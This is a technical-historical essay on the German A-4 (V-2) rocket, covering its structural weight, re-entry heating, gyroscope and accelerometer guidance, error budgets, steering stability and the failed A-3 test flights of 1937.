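The steel shell around the tanks weighed more than twice as much as the tanks. Its thin skin accounted for only about 150 kg. Most of the other 270 kg was probably in the ribs and lengthwise strips that kept the skin from buckling. At 6 g, the peak acceleration given in the manual, the warhead and control section pressed down on the shell with a force of nearly 9 tonnes. The shell also had to withstand handling on the ground. At Peenemünde, two cranes, one attached at the rocket's nose and the other at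 its middle, swung it upright.

In the control section, the batteries, power converters and main junction box weighed 120 kg, over ten times as much as the gyroscopes. A more accurate guidance system used a stabilized platform that weighed 100 lb (45 kg), according to Mueller's *A History of Inertial Guidance*. Its builders saved weight by making the supporting rings from hollow steel boxes instead of solid aluminium alloy. By the sensitivity formula, an extra 45 kg reduces the rocket's final speed by about 16 m/s.

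### A body that had to come back in one piece

The warhead stayed attached to the rocket until it reached the target, so the whole body had to fall back through the atmosphere without breaking up. The rocket needed its fins on the way down as well as up. According to the White Sands Missile Range Museum, it tumbled or fell tail first in the thin upper air until the air was dense enough for the fins to turn the nose down.

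Air friction heated the skin severely. Gollin describes two ways the Peenemünde engineers measured this. In the wind tunnel, they used rubber-like models with temperature sensors in the surface, and found that the skin would not exceed 600 °C. For flight tests, they set small discs of different metals into the skin, each with a known melting point and its own electrical circuit. When a disc melted, the rocket sent a radio signal. The flight tests showed no temperature above 650 °C. The manual gives a lower range of 300 to 500 °C.

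Aluminium loses most of its strength well below its melting point of 660 °C. Steel also weakens when heated, but it can still carry a load at 500 °C. The shell had to survive re-entry, which was a strong reason to make it of steel, even though aluminium would have been lighter. The tanks could be aluminium because the shell kept most of the hot air away from them.

Even the steel shell was not strong enough, and A-4s kept breaking up on the way down. The engineers suspected the alcohol tank, among other things. The shell was not airtight, so the air pressure inside it varied from end to end and pushed the tanks towards the tail, hard enough to tear them from their mountings. The engineers designed a stronger mounting that held the tank in broad steel strips. The factory made about a hundred, but the programme rejected the design for operational rockets because it was too heavy.

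The warhead also served as ballast. When the Americans replaced the explosive with scientific instruments, they found that the nose had to weigh about 2,000 lb to keep the rocket stable. They added lead if the instruments were too light. The A-4's designers could not have gained much range by fitting a lighter warhead unless they also changed the fins or moved other weight forward.

### What later designers saved

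Later long-range missiles released the warhead after engine cut-off. The empty body was then no longer needed and could burn or break up. Only the warhead needed protection from heat, so designers could build the rest of the rocket for the climb alone, with a lighter shell and smaller fins.

If a detachable warhead had let the A-4's designers halve the weight of the shell and the ribbed tail structure, the rocket would have been nearly 450 kg lighter. By a rough calculation, its ideal speed would have risen by about 180 m/s and its range by nearly a quarter, from 335 km to just over 400 km.

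The A-4 also carried two sets of walls, one to hold the liquids and one to hold the rocket together. A tank that forms part of the outer body can do both jobs. The Viking's builders built the alcohol tank this way first and the oxygen tank later, and they used mostly aluminium. Early Vikings stood on their fins, as the A-4 did, but the later model stood on the base of its body, so its fins could be lighter.

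These changes account for much of the Viking's mass ratio of 5, but the Viking also didn't have to carry the A-4's warhead, a tonne of explosive and casing. Without it, the A-4 would have had a ratio of 4.1.

When a tank carries the rocket's load, the whole rocket depends on the pressure inside that tank. In June 1953 the tail of a Viking rocket exploded at launch. The crew put out the fire, but propellant was leaking from a tank and leaving a partial vacuum inside. The tank began to dimple, and its collapse would have brought down the rocket. A lieutenant on the launch team fired a rifle bullet through the tank to let air in, and the rebuilt rocket flew the following year.

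By the 1960s, structures had become far lighter relative to the propellant they held. The first stage of the Saturn V weighed 305,000 lb empty and held 4.5 million lb of propellants, according to NASA's *Structural System*. It needed 7 kg of structure and engines for every 100 kg of propellant, while the A-4 without its warhead needed 32 kg. This is consistent with RAND's finding about size, because RAND expected weight ratios to improve slowly through better technology, and the Saturn V came two decades later.

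### How much of the problem was weight itself

The A-4 reached a mass ratio of 3.3 largely because it was big and used pumps. Goddard's rockets of 1939–41 had pumps but weighed only about 200 kg, and their ratio was at most 2.3. The Wasserfall weighed nearly 4 tonnes but used nitrogen at about 25 atmospheres, instead of pumps, to push out its propellants, and its ratio was 2.1.

This comparison is suggestive but imperfect. The Wasserfall had wings and a body built to withstand sideways accelerations of 12 g, and its tanks had to store acid for months, all of which added weight. Goddard wrote that he had made no special attempt at lightness in the rockets he flew in 1930–32, because he first wanted them to perform reliably.

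The A-4's structure was also fairly conservative. Its separate tanks, steel shell and large fins all left room for improvement, and its designers used familiar metals. Even so, a calculation by the same method as the one for pressure feed shows that the empty rocket could have been about 660 kg (17%) heavier and still reached the original goal of 250 km. By 1944 the army needed most of this margin, because London was about 300 km from the launch sites in the Netherlands. That may help explain why the programme rejected the heavier tank mounting.

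For a rocket with a range of 250 km, structural weight constantly constrained the designers but was not a separate barrier. Once they had chosen to use pumps and a launch weight of 12.5 tonnes, ordinary construction was light enough.

Weight was a much greater obstacle to the space travel that Tsiolkovskiy and Oberth had in mind. RAND's engineers thought they could reduce the structure of an alcohol rocket, including its engine and controls, to 16% of its launch weight. With no payload, such a rocket would have a mass ratio of 6.25 and, at the A-4's exhaust velocity, an ideal speed of 3,700 m/s. Staying in orbit takes about 7,600 m/s. Hydrogen would give a faster exhaust, but it is so light that it needs enormous tanks, and RAND put the structure of a hydrogen rocket at 25% of its launch weight. RAND concluded that a single rocket could not reach orbit with either fuel, and proposed stages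 that would drop away as their tanks emptied.

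## Sensing direction and speed with gyroscopes

Even a rocket light enough to reach 250 km will miss its target if it points the wrong way or shuts off its engine at the wrong speed. The theorists had suggested gyroscopes for direction but no instrument for measuring speed. The A-4 needed instruments for both, and they had to work while the rocket accelerated at up to about five times gravity.

### Why a spinning wheel holds its direction

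A spinning wheel has angular momentum, which measures how much turning motion it carries and about which axis. For a wheel of mass m with nearly all its mass in the rim, at radius r, spinning at ω radians a second, the angular momentum is

H = mr²ω

and it points along the axle. Only a twist, or torque, can change it. Each second, a torque T adds an amount T of angular momentum about the axis of the twist.

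Suppose the torque tries to tip the axle over. A wheel at rest simply tips, faster and faster. In a spinning wheel, the torque adds a little angular momentum at right angles to the large amount already there. The total stays almost the same size but points in a slightly different direction, so the axle swings slowly sideways at the rate

Ω = T/H

Engineers call this swing precession. It stays slow as long as the torque is small, and it stops when the torque stops.

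A 1.5 g weight hanging from a 1 cm lever exerts enough torque to tip over a stationary 1 kg wheel with a radius of 5 cm in about five seconds. If the wheel is spinning at 20,000 revolutions per minute, the same torque turns its axle by a tenth of a degree in a minute.

Instrument makers mount the wheel in gimbals, a set of rings pivoted inside one another, so that the vehicle can turn without twisting the wheel. Electrical contacts on the pivots measure the angle between the two. DGON, the German Institute of Navigation, traces the gimballed gyroscope to the astronomer Bohnenberger in 1810. Anschütz and Sperry sold the first gyroscopic navigation instruments at the beginning of the twentieth century, so the basic device was already on the market when rocket builders needed it.

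### Why it drifts, and why acceleration makes it worse

Real pivots have friction, so they drag on the wheel whenever the vehicle turns. Imbalance twists the wheel too. If the 1 kg wheel sits 0.015 mm (about a fifth of the thickness of a human hair) off centre along its axle, gravity alone makes it drift a tenth of a degree per minute.

In an accelerating rocket, everything presses on its supports as if it had become heavier. At five times gravity, the torque from a given imbalance is five times as large, and the loaded bearings have more friction. The supports also bend, which shifts the wheel further off centre. Both this shift and the force on the wheel grow in proportion to the acceleration, so the resulting torque grows with the square of the acceleration. Fritz Mueller, who designed several of the German instruments, found that gimbal rings were especially prone to bending.

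Aircraft instruments corrected drift with a pendulum that slowly pulled the gyroscope back to the vertical. Ernst Steinhoff, who led the guidance work at Peenemünde, recalled in *Development of the German A-4 guidance and control system, 1939* (1977) that aircraft gyroscopes drifted intolerably unless the pendulum was correcting them. As Tsiolkovskiy had realized, a hanging weight can't show the vertical in a rocket under power, so the A-4's gyroscopes had to run uncorrected from lift-off to cut-off.

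According to the engineer Otto Müller's *The control system of the V-2 rocket* (1956), the programme chose gyroscopes that drifted by no more than 0.1 to 0.2 degrees a minute in the laboratory, or 6 to 12 degrees an hour. Mueller gives about 10 degrees an hour for early aircraft gyroscopes, so the A-4's were hardly any better on this measure. They were usable because the engine burned for only about a minute, and after it stopped, the direction the rocket pointed had little effect on where it went.

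### The error budget

Dornberger's specification allowed a miss of 0.3% of the range, or 750 m on a 250 km shot. An error of one part in 1,000 in the cut-off speed changes the range by about 500 m, two-thirds of the allowed miss.

Errors in the angle of climb mattered much less. The designers chose a path 49 degrees from the vertical at cut-off because, as Otto Müller explained, this gave the longest range for a given speed. Near that maximum, small changes in the angle hardly affect the range. A simple calculation shows that an error of one degree shortens it by only 0.06%, or 150 m.

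Sideways errors have no such safe angle. In 65 seconds, a drift of 0.1 to 0.2 degrees a minute adds up to 0.11 to 0.22 degrees. Multiplying that angle, in radians, by 250 km gives a miss of 470 to 950 m. The error actually builds up gradually during the burn, but summing the sideways thrust second by second gives a similar answer.

These drift rates were measured under ordinary gravity. In flight, the instruments were under an average load of about 3.3 times gravity. If all the drift came from imbalance, the drift in flight would be 3.3 times as large, and the miss would be between 1.6 and 3.1 km.

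Wind caused a further error that a gyroscope could not detect. Even when the controls keep a rocket pointing in the right direction, it drifts sideways with the wind. If it picked up the full speed of a 10 m/s crosswind and coasted at that sideways speed for four minutes, it would land 2.4 km to one side.

| Source of error | Size of error | Miss on a 250 km shot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at cut-off | 0.1%, or 1.6 m/s | 500 m in range |
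| Angle of climb at cut-off | 1 degree | 150 m in range |
| Gyroscope drift at the laboratory rate | 0.11 to 0.22 degrees | 470 to 950 m sideways |
| Gyroscope drift increased by acceleration | 0.36 to 0.72 degrees | 1.6 to 3.1 km sideways |
| Crosswind | 10 m/s | up to 2.4 km sideways |

The programme could meet the specification for range if it measured speed accurately enough. To meet the specification for sideways error, it needed either much better gyroscopes or a way to detect that the rocket had left its intended path.

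### From one heavy wheel to the LEV-3

The army's A-2 rocket of 1934 used a gyroscope to steady it directly. The designers fixed a large wheel rigidly inside the rocket, between the oxygen and the fuel, and let it coast during the flight. Both A-2s climbed well, but a gust makes a rocket of this design precess slowly at right angles to the push, with nothing to return it to its original direction.

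Mueller credits Goddard with the first rocket to use a gyroscope only as a sensor, in the spring of 1935. The gyroscope operated vanes in the exhaust and tilted the rocket from a vertical climb towards horizontal flight. The rocket reached 4,800 feet and travelled 2.5 miles.

The German A-3 of 1937 was far more ambitious. Three gyroscopes measured how fast the rocket was turning, and two more held a platform level. Accelerometers on the platform were meant to detect sideways motion, including drift in the wind. Mueller thought the principle was sound but the system was too complex for the instruments of the time, and none of the A-3's flights succeeded. The A-5, which first flew with its full guidance system in October 1939, had a simpler arrangement and became the test vehicle for the A-4's instruments.

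Most A-4s used a set called the LEV-3, which had two gyroscopes. One sensed pitch, the forward tilt of the rocket, and the other sensed yaw, a turn to the left or right, and roll about the long axis. Mueller describes two free gyroscopes, and a surviving set described in V2 Rocket History's *Missile guidance equipment* has two gyroscopes on a plate, with mountings for a missing accelerometer. Schulze describes the LEV-3 as having a three-axis stabilized platform, but he seems to confuse it with a later system.

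Before launch, the crew levelled this plate and used an optical instrument to point one edge at the target. A pointing error of a tenth of a degree would have made the rocket miss by over 400 m at a range of 250 km, as much as the drift of a good gyroscope would.

The pitch gyroscope also had to make the rocket lean over gradually as it climbed. In the first guided rockets, an electrical signal made the gyroscope precess. Engineers later used a timer to turn the contacts that measured the gyroscope's angle instead, and the controls tilted the rocket until the measured angle returned to zero. Otto Müller says this worked better, and it avoided applying torque to the gyroscope, which had to be free of torque to stay accurate.

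### How small errors in acceleration add up

An accelerometer measures changes in a rocket's speed rather than the speed itself. The simplest kind is a weight held between springs. When the rocket accelerates, the weight lags behind, and the distance it moves is proportional to the acceleration. Integrating (adding up) acceleration over time gives speed, and integrating speed gives distance.

Integration also adds up errors. Steinhoff describes a 1930 flight from Berlin-Adlershof with a gyro-stabilized platform and integrating accelerometers. After three hours, the crew could see they were near the Dutch border, but the instruments gave a position somewhere in Australia, and they abandoned the attempt.

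The instruments need not have been as bad as that sounds. A steady error a in acceleration grows into an error in position of

x = ½at²

Over three hours, a constant error of only 0.24 m/s² in measured acceleration, about one-fortieth of gravity, would produce a position error of 14,000 km, roughly the distance from Germany to Australia. A platform tilted by 1.4 degrees would cause an acceleration error of this size, because its accelerometers would register part of the force supporting them against gravity as forward acceleration.

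Over the A-4's 65-second burn, the same error would shift the calculated position by only 500 m. The error in speed would be 0.24 m/s² × 65 s, or 16 m/s, which is 1% of the cut-off speed and would put the rocket about 5 km off in range. The short burn made the problem much easier than navigating an aircraft, but the speed measurement still had to be ten times more accurate.

The idea was older than the A-4. According to the abstract of *History of inertial navigators and some thoughts on research management* (1967), Henri Busignies made early, unpatented suggestions for this kind of navigation, and Johann Maria Boykow was issued a patent in 1938. Boykow had directed the development of ship's gyroscopes at the Berlin firm Kreiselgeräte. Steinhoff says that without precise instruments, nobody knew what properties a working system would need.

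### An unbalanced gyroscope that measures speed

Mueller, who worked for Kreiselgeräte, built the A-4's main speed instrument by using imbalance deliberately. He mounted a gyroscope with its weight off centre by a known distance l. When the rocket accelerates at a, the off-centre mass m exerts a torque of mla, and the gyroscope precesses at the rate

Ω = mla/H

The gyroscope turns at a rate proportional to the rocket's acceleration, so the total angle it has turned through is proportional to the speed gained, and no separate device is needed to integrate the acceleration. A small motor counteracted the friction in the gyroscope's bearings. Before launch, the crew set the angle that corresponded to the required speed. When the gyroscope reached that angle, a contact closed and sent the signal to cut off the engine.

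The accelerometer was accurate to between one part in 1,000 and one part in 10,000. Mueller called it very simple and reliable, and it flew on most A-4s. Dornberger's group therefore had an instrument that met its specification for speed accuracy within a few years of setting it.

Two other engineers, Buchhold and Wagner, measured speed with an electrochemical cell. In their instrument, acceleration pushed on a pivoted arm, and a coil carrying an electric current held it back. The current was therefore proportional to the acceleration. It also passed through the cell, where the crew had coated one electrode with silver before launch. In flight the current stripped off the silver, and once it was all gone, the voltage jumped and triggered engine cut-off.

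The crew could set this instrument using gravity as the standard. In Steinhoff's example, at an acceleration of a tenth of gravity, the instrument takes 1,682 seconds (28 minutes) to deposit the silver for a speed of 1,650 m/s. A timing error of a tenth of a second would then change the cut-off speed by only 0.1 m/s.

Neither instrument could detect gravity in flight, because gravity pulls equally on the rocket and on the weight inside the accelerometer and so doesn't move one relative to the other. The instruments therefore measured the speed added by the engine minus the speed lost to drag, and the engineers had to subtract in advance the speed gravity would take away.

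That correction depended on the burning time. An engine with 1.5% less thrust than planned would take about a second longer to reach the preset reading. In that second gravity would take away at least another 6 m/s, which shortens a 250 km shot by about 2 km, although the rocket would make up part of the loss by travelling further before cut-off. A rocket with a perfect accelerometer could therefore still miss by more than the specification allowed if its engine was slightly weak.

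### Measuring speed by radio

In 1936 Dornberger had expected to cut off the engine by radio. A radio wave from a moving transmitter arrives at a slightly different frequency, and the size of this Doppler shift gives the transmitter's speed along the line to the receiver. This method measures the rocket's actual speed, so it needs no correction for gravity.

At 1,600 m/s the Doppler effect changes the signal's frequency by only about five parts in a million, so measuring speed to one part in 1,000 requires detecting a change of five parts in a billion. If the rocket carried its own transmitter, its frequency would have to agree with a standard on the ground to that accuracy throughout the flight. Steinhoff's group avoided this by sending a signal up from the ground. Equipment in the rocket multiplied its frequency and sent it back, and the ground station compared the returned signal with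 its own signal multiplied in the same way. Any drift in the transmitter then affected both signals and cancelled out.

Radio could also correct sideways errors. A transmitter behind the launch site marked a vertical plane towards the target, and a receiver in the rocket detected any departure from it. Unlike a gyroscope, this system could detect drift caused by wind. Mueller says the beam reduced the sideways error to about 800 m.

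An enemy might jam radio guidance, so in autumn 1939 the group decided to develop radio and self-contained systems side by side. In the end, Dornberger found no sign that the Allies had interfered with the radio. He recalled that a quarter of all the rockets fired had followed a radio beam, and that one regiment launched these beam-guided rockets from a site near Zwolle in the Netherlands for four months. Arthur Bauer, who published Otto Müller's paper online with his own notes, claims that the A-4s fired in the war had no radio guidance. Dornberger's account is more credible because he ran the programme and named the launch site.

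### Stopping the engine in two steps

After the signal to shut down the engine, the valves took time to close, and the propellants already past them kept burning. The engineers could allow for the average extra speed, but the delay varied from one engine to the next, so a correctly timed signal could still leave the rocket at the wrong speed.

At full thrust, a variation of three hundredths of a second in valve timing used up the permitted speed error of one part in 1,000. The engineers introduced faster valves and also reduced the thrust to 8 tonnes shortly before shutdown. Steinhoff says the rocket then "crept" towards its final speed. By a rough calculation, it still gained about 12 m/s every second, but the same variation in timing now changed its speed by less than 0.4 m/s.

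The A-4's builders could have accepted a less precise engine cut-off if they had wanted only distance and not accuracy. Mueller's account of the later Jupiter missile also describes a two-step cut-off for accuracy, with a small separate engine making the final adjustment.

### The professors of 1939 and the stabilized platform

In autumn 1939 Peenemünde invited a group of prominent German and Austrian professors to help find a way to measure a rocket's position and speed accurately enough that it would miss its target by no more than a tenth of one per cent of the range. This was stricter than Dornberger's original figure. Steinhoff says that the professors, who had heard lectures on the conditions of flight and watched engine tests, concluded unanimously that the task was beyond the state of the art and therefore impossible.

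Steinhoff's group asked them to think again, and three months later five of them came back with proposed solutions. Steinhoff calls these solutions fundamental to the A-4 and to later navigation in space. Work was also under way inside the programme. An archive lists a report from that November, *Velocity and Trajectory Measurement through integration of Acceleration* (Zinke, 1939), on the method the later instruments used.

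The professors who called the accuracy target impossible were right about the accuracy available during the war. Steinhoff claims that the programme's calculations and control methods kept statistical errors below 0.1% of the range, but the test firings that Mueller and Otto Müller report missed by more than ten times as much. Steinhoff himself says that gyroscopes and accelerometers improved by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the three decades after 1939. The five professors who returned had found methods that could eventually reach the target, but sufficiently accurate instruments took much longer to develop.

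The most advanced of these methods was a platform that three gyroscopes held in a fixed direction while the rocket turned around it. It was working by 1943. When friction in the gimbals began to twist the platform, one of the gyroscopes precessed and closed a contact, which switched on a motor that countered the twist. Because the motors overcame the gimbals' friction, only the much smaller friction in each gyroscope's own bearings could make the platform drift.

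The platform also kept the accelerometers pointing in fixed directions. One pointed along the planned path at cut-off and measured speed. Another pointed from the launch stand towards the planned cut-off point, and an integrator added up its readings twice to give distance. If a weak engine brought the rocket to the right speed too late, the system used the distance reading to adjust the cut-off speed. A third accelerometer measured sideways motion with a coil that moved in a magnet, as in a loudspeaker. It served the same purpose as the radio beam but needed no signal that anyone could jam.

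Before launch, the crew had to spend 20 to 30 minutes leveling the platform with two pendulums. The pendulums switched off just before lift-off. Steinhoff says that the instruments almost reached their intended accuracy but that their reliability, including that of the electronics, was disappointing.

### The accuracy reached

With the LEV-3, half of the rockets fell within 5 km of the target at a range of 200 km, according to Mueller. That is 2.5% of the range, about eight times the 0.3% that Dornberger had specified. The radio beam reduced the sideways error to 0.4% of the range, close to the specification, but did not reduce errors in range.

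| System | Error in range | Error sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Specified in 1936 | 0.6 km at 200 km | 0.6 km at 200 km |
| LEV-3 | half within a circle of 5 km radius | (same circle) |
| LEV-3 with radio beam | – | about 0.8 km |
| Platform, according to Mueller | half within 4.2 km | half within 2.4 km |
| Platform, according to Otto Müller | half within 3.4 km | half within 2.7 km |

The platform's figures look better than the LEV-3's because each counts errors in only one direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, a circle containing half of the platform's shots would have a radius of 5.7 km by Mueller's figures and 5.3 km by Otto Müller's. On this evidence, the platform was no more accurate than the two-gyroscope set it was meant to improve on. Only a few rockets carried it, though, and those in Otto Müller's figures flew without the sideways accelerometer. The engineers tested that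 accelerometer only once. The rocket landed 0.5 km to the side, which is encouraging, but one flight is not much evidence.

Dornberger's figures from the war fit the LEV-3 result if the sizes he gave for his circles are diameters. Of the rockets that landed within his 18-mile circle, 44% also landed within a six-mile circle, close to the 47% predicted from Mueller's figure. Mueller's figure also implies that practically every working rocket would land inside the larger circle, but a quarter of those launched did not. Ordinary drift can't explain such large misses, so most of those rockets probably failed in some way.

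Dornberger blamed the missed specification on the high drift rate, which he said nobody could reduce further at that stage of the war. Drift is only part of the explanation, because it acts mainly sideways and the platform's largest errors were in range. Variations in thrust and engine shutdown probably mattered at least as much.

### Whether the rocket had to be accurate

A rocket can fly a long way and still miss its target. In Schulze's list, the flight of 3 October 1942 counts as a full success because the rocket stayed on its calculated path. On the next flight, on 21 October, the rocket came down at 147 km, which still counted as a partial success.

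If distance had been the only goal, the A-4 could have flown without an accelerometer, burning its propellants until one tank ran dry. A 1% error in the proportion of alcohol to oxygen would then have changed its range by about 3%. It could also have used much worse gyroscopes. A drift of one to two degrees a minute, ten times the laboratory limit, would have put it 5 to 9 km off to the side at a range of 250 km and barely shortened its flight. It still needed a reliable direction reference to tilt correctly and stay on course, but aircraft instruments of the 1930s were already good enough for that.

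A weapon needed much greater accuracy. If half of the rockets aimed at a factory 200 m across and 200 km away landed within 5 km of it, each rocket would have about a 1 in 3,600 chance of hitting it. Dornberger counted 3,745 successful launches during the campaign, so the army could have expected about one hit if it had aimed all of them at that factory. If half had landed within 0.6 km, as the specification might have meant, about one rocket in 50 would have hit.

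In June 1943, before the attacks began, the British office studying German weapons reported that controlling the rocket in flight was the main difficulty (Air Scientific Intelligence, 1943). The office predicted that the rocket would be erratic if Hitler forced it into use early, and that London would then be the only worthwhile target.

Dornberger argued after the war that the A-4 had come at least two years too late. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the historian Dieter Hölsken thinks guided missiles came too early, because wartime electronics and computers were too primitive to make them cost-effective. The accuracy figures support Hölsken, at least for a rocket carrying a tonne of ordinary explosive, since the same rockets would have been no more likely to hit a factory in 1942.

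Better gyroscopes were already in development. Siemens was working on bearings that floated the moving parts in liquid. Kreiselgeräte was working on bearings that supported them on a thin film of gas, which almost eliminated friction. Only a north-seeking gyroscope for the artillery reached production before the war ended. In the 1950s Mueller and his colleagues in the United States used air bearings in the platform of the Jupiter missile, which had a range of about 1,500 miles.

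## Keeping the rocket stable and steering it

A gyroscope can detect that a rocket is pointing the wrong way, but something else has to turn it back. The German army's A-3 had gyroscopes, movable vanes in its exhaust and motors to turn them, yet all four A-3s launched in December 1937 went off course within seconds. The vanes have to produce enough force to overcome the wind and any unevenness in the thrust. They also have to act quickly, because a correction of the right size can make a rocket swing wider if it comes a tenth of a second late.

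### Why steering by the angle alone fails

Let φ be the small angle between the direction the rocket points and the planned direction, and β the angle of the vanes. The rate of turn is φ′, and φ″ is the rate at which φ′ changes. Busjahn (2008), in *Der Analogcomputer als Medium der Zeitmanipulation*, gives the equation that the Peenemünde group used for small rotations about each axis. With one letter changed, it is

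Iφ″ + Dφ′ + C₁φ + C₂β = 0

Here, I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard the rocket is to turn. Dφ′ is the air's resistance to turning, C₁φ is the torque from the air pressing on the body and fins, and C₂β is the torque from the vanes.

Just after lift-off the rocket is too slow for the air to provide much damping or support. Leaving out both air terms gives Iφ″ = −C₂β. The obvious way to steer is to turn the vanes in proportion to the error, so that β = A₀φ. The equation then becomes

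φ″ = −kφ, with k = C₂A₀/I

The same equation describes a weight on a spring. The vanes push the nose back towards the planned direction, but it is turning fastest when it gets there and nothing stops it, so it swings equally far to the other side, and stronger steering only makes it swing faster.

In practice the swing grows, because no vane moves instantly. Suppose the vanes always take the position that was right a short time τ ago. The error then was roughly φ − τφ′, so

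φ″ − kτφ′ + kφ = 0

The steering delay adds energy to the rocket's swing because it makes the damping term in the equation of motion negative. Friction would make that term positive and drain energy. If a rocket swings once every three seconds and its vanes respond a tenth of a second late, each swing is nearly twice as wide as the last. An error of one degree would grow past 60 degrees in about 19 seconds. Ulmann writes in *Von der Raketensteuerung zum Analogrechner* that such swings quickly produce forces strong enough to destroy the rocket's structure.

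The cure is to steer by the rate of turn as well, so that β = A₀φ + A₁φ′. To a first approximation, the equation becomes

φ″ + k(A₁/A₀ − τ)φ′ + kφ = 0

The swing now dies away if A₁/A₀ is longer than the delay. Busjahn lists ideal weights for the A-4 of 10 for the angle and 4 for its rate, a ratio of 0.4 seconds if time is measured in seconds. With that ratio, the vanes respond to φ + 0.4φ′, which is roughly the error 0.4 seconds from now, so they start moving back before the nose reaches the planned direction. In the example above, this would halve the swing about once a second.

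### Goddard's flight of March 1935

Goddard's 1935 rocket with a gyroscope and exhaust vanes belonged to a series of pressure-fed rockets with parachutes. These rockets were 13.5 to just over 15 feet long and weighed 58 to 85 lb empty, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica's *Goddard A*.

Goddard described the 28 March flight in his 1936 paper. He had set the gyroscope to apply a correction only when the rocket was 10 degrees or more from the vertical. The rocket went first to the left and then to the right before settling into a smooth, rather flat path. Some swinging was to be expected, since the correction began only after the rocket was well off course. It died out, perhaps because the air damped it as the rocket gained speed.

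In this account the gyroscope turned the rocket back towards the vertical, so the 2.5 miles the rocket travelled sideways may have been unplanned. Mueller says instead that the gyroscope tilted the rocket towards the horizontal. Either way, the vanes produced enough force to turn a rocket in flight.

Goddard kept improving the system, and on 1 February 1937 he launched a rocket with a gyroscope and vanes in both the air and the exhaust. It flew for 20.5 seconds and rose 1,870 feet, and Encyclopedia Astronautica records that it "corrected well". The Germans gained little from this work. Dornberger said that they never saw almost 90% of Goddard's patents, particularly those on jet rudders, stabilization and control.

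### Four A-3s in eight days

The A-3 was supposed to take off without guide rails, standing on its fins, and climb to 20 km. The army launched four from the Greifswalder Oie, a small island in the Baltic. Mueller counts five, but the detailed accounts give dates for only four. The table combines Zak's history with the launch log in *Aggregate-3 (A-3)*.

| Launch in 1937 | Change | What happened | Where it fell |
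|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December | – | The parachute opened after 3 to 5 seconds and burned in the exhaust. The rocket tipped over and its engine stopped at 6.3 seconds. | About 300 m from the stand |
| 6 December | No marker dye on the outside | The parachute opened after 3 seconds and the rocket tipped over again. | 5 m offshore |
| 8 December | A flare instead of the parachute | The rocket turned into the wind and rose only about 100 m. The flare fired after 4 seconds. | 2 km out to sea |
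| 11 December | None | The rocket curved into the wind and its engine stopped. | In the sea |

The first rocket carried dye to colour the water where it came down. During a delay of several hours, moisture condensed on the cold rocket, and the dye ran into an electrical connection and caused short circuits. The short circuits explained the late start but not the crash, and eyewitnesses contradicted one another about how the rocket had behaved.

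The engineers first blamed the parachute, which had opened far too early on the first two flights and could plausibly have dragged the rocket over. The third launch made this explanation unlikely, because that rocket carried a flare instead of a parachute and still lost its course.

The parachute's early opening was probably a symptom of another fault. Zak says that the parachute was supposed to open at the top of the flight, when the rocket reached a horizontal position. If it opened after three seconds, either the rocket had already turned a long way or its instruments wrongly showed that it had. The engine shutdowns also look like symptoms. *Aggregate-3 (A-3)* calls them engine failures, but according to its own log, the first engine stopped automatically because the rocket had tipped too far.

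The engineers next suspected the wind. According to Zak, they decided to wait for a calm day before the fourth launch, but the launch log records high wind again. That rocket failed too, and no A-3 rose above about 900 m.

Wind is most troublesome in the first few seconds. The A-3's thrust was twice its weight, so it gained about 10 m/s every second. After three seconds, a crosswind of 10 m/s would make the air meet it at an angle of 18 degrees. Fins at the tail turn a rocket's nose into the oncoming air, as the tail of a weathercock does. To hold the A-3 upright, the exhaust vanes had to produce as much torque as the fins did at that angle, however well the steering was timed.

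Suspicion fell on the gyroscopes and the controls they worked only after the launches, though some colleagues of Boykow, the late head of the gyroscope team, had already questioned his design. McCutcheon says the guidance system responded too slowly to keep the rocket on its path, and Zak describes it as presumably underpowered. Weapons and Warfare says it could not control the rocket beyond 30 degrees. If so, the gyroscopes may have lost their reference once the rocket turned that far, which would help explain why the parachutes and flares came out so soon.

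### The A-5

The group proposed an entirely new control system and estimated that developing it would take 18 months, until the middle of 1939. The first full-sized A-5 flew on 1 October 1939, nearly 22 months after the last A-3, so the estimate was about four months too short.

The group named the new rocket A-5 because it had already reserved "A-4" for the large one. McCutcheon says work on the A-4 waited for the A-5, while *Aggregate-3 (A-3)* says it continued. The second account must be right about the engine, since Thiel's team was testing fuel sprays throughout this period.

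The engineers already knew the A-5's engine from the A-3, so they could concentrate on the new fins and controls and trace failures more easily. They bought control systems from three firms, and all of the systems could hold the rocket's direction and tilt it along a planned path. Mueller describes one in which instruments above a stabilized platform sensed how fast the rocket was turning. The system combined their signals with its other signals and used aluminium rods to move the exhaust vanes.

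The group could also recover the A-5, which carried two parachutes and could float for about two hours. They flew many of the rockets more than once. Reusing a rocket costs less than building a new one, and engineers can examine the recovered vanes and instruments for damage. The four A-3s had exploded or ended up in the sea, leaving the engineers to argue over what the witnesses had seen.

### Fins at several times the speed of sound

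In 1936 the accepted view was still that no finned body could fly stably at supersonic speed, which the A-4 would have to do. Spin had kept artillery shells stable at such speeds for decades, but the A-4 could not spin because its gyroscopes and vanes had to keep the same orientation around its long axis.

A finned rocket is stable if its centre of pressure, the point where the air's sideways push effectively acts, lies behind its centre of gravity. The push then turns the nose back towards the oncoming air. In the rotation equation, C₁ is positive when the centre of pressure is behind the centre of gravity and negative when it is in front.

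There was a good reason to doubt that C₁ would stay positive. By the standard formula for a thin plate in supersonic flow, the sideways force per degree is proportional to

1/√(M² − 1)

where M is the Mach number, the speed divided by the speed of sound. From Mach 1.5 to Mach 4.5, this falls by about three-quarters at the same air pressure. The force on a pointed nose changes much less. As the rocket speeds up, the fins therefore contribute a smaller share of the total force and the centre of pressure moves forward. Fins that are large enough at Mach 1.5 may be too small at Mach 4.5.

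So the old belief was based on a real danger, but bigger fins or a different shape could overcome it. The group redesigned the A-3's shape three times between July and September 1936 in response to wind-tunnel tests, which confirmed at the end of September that the third version was stable. *Aggregate-3 (A-3)* says these changes made the rocket stable at supersonic speeds. Spaceline's *History of Rocketry Chapter 4* dates the first wind-tunnel data on the A-4's basic shape to 1936 and 1937.

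These tests did not settle the design of the fins. The A-3's fins spanned only 1.4 times the width of its body, and a ring joined their tips. McCutcheon lists exhaust damage to the fins and ring at higher altitudes among the A-3's problems. An exhaust jet spreads as the outside air gets thinner, but no A-3 climbed high enough for this to matter much, so the engineers probably predicted the damage rather than observed it. The A-4's fins spanned 2.1 times the width of its body.

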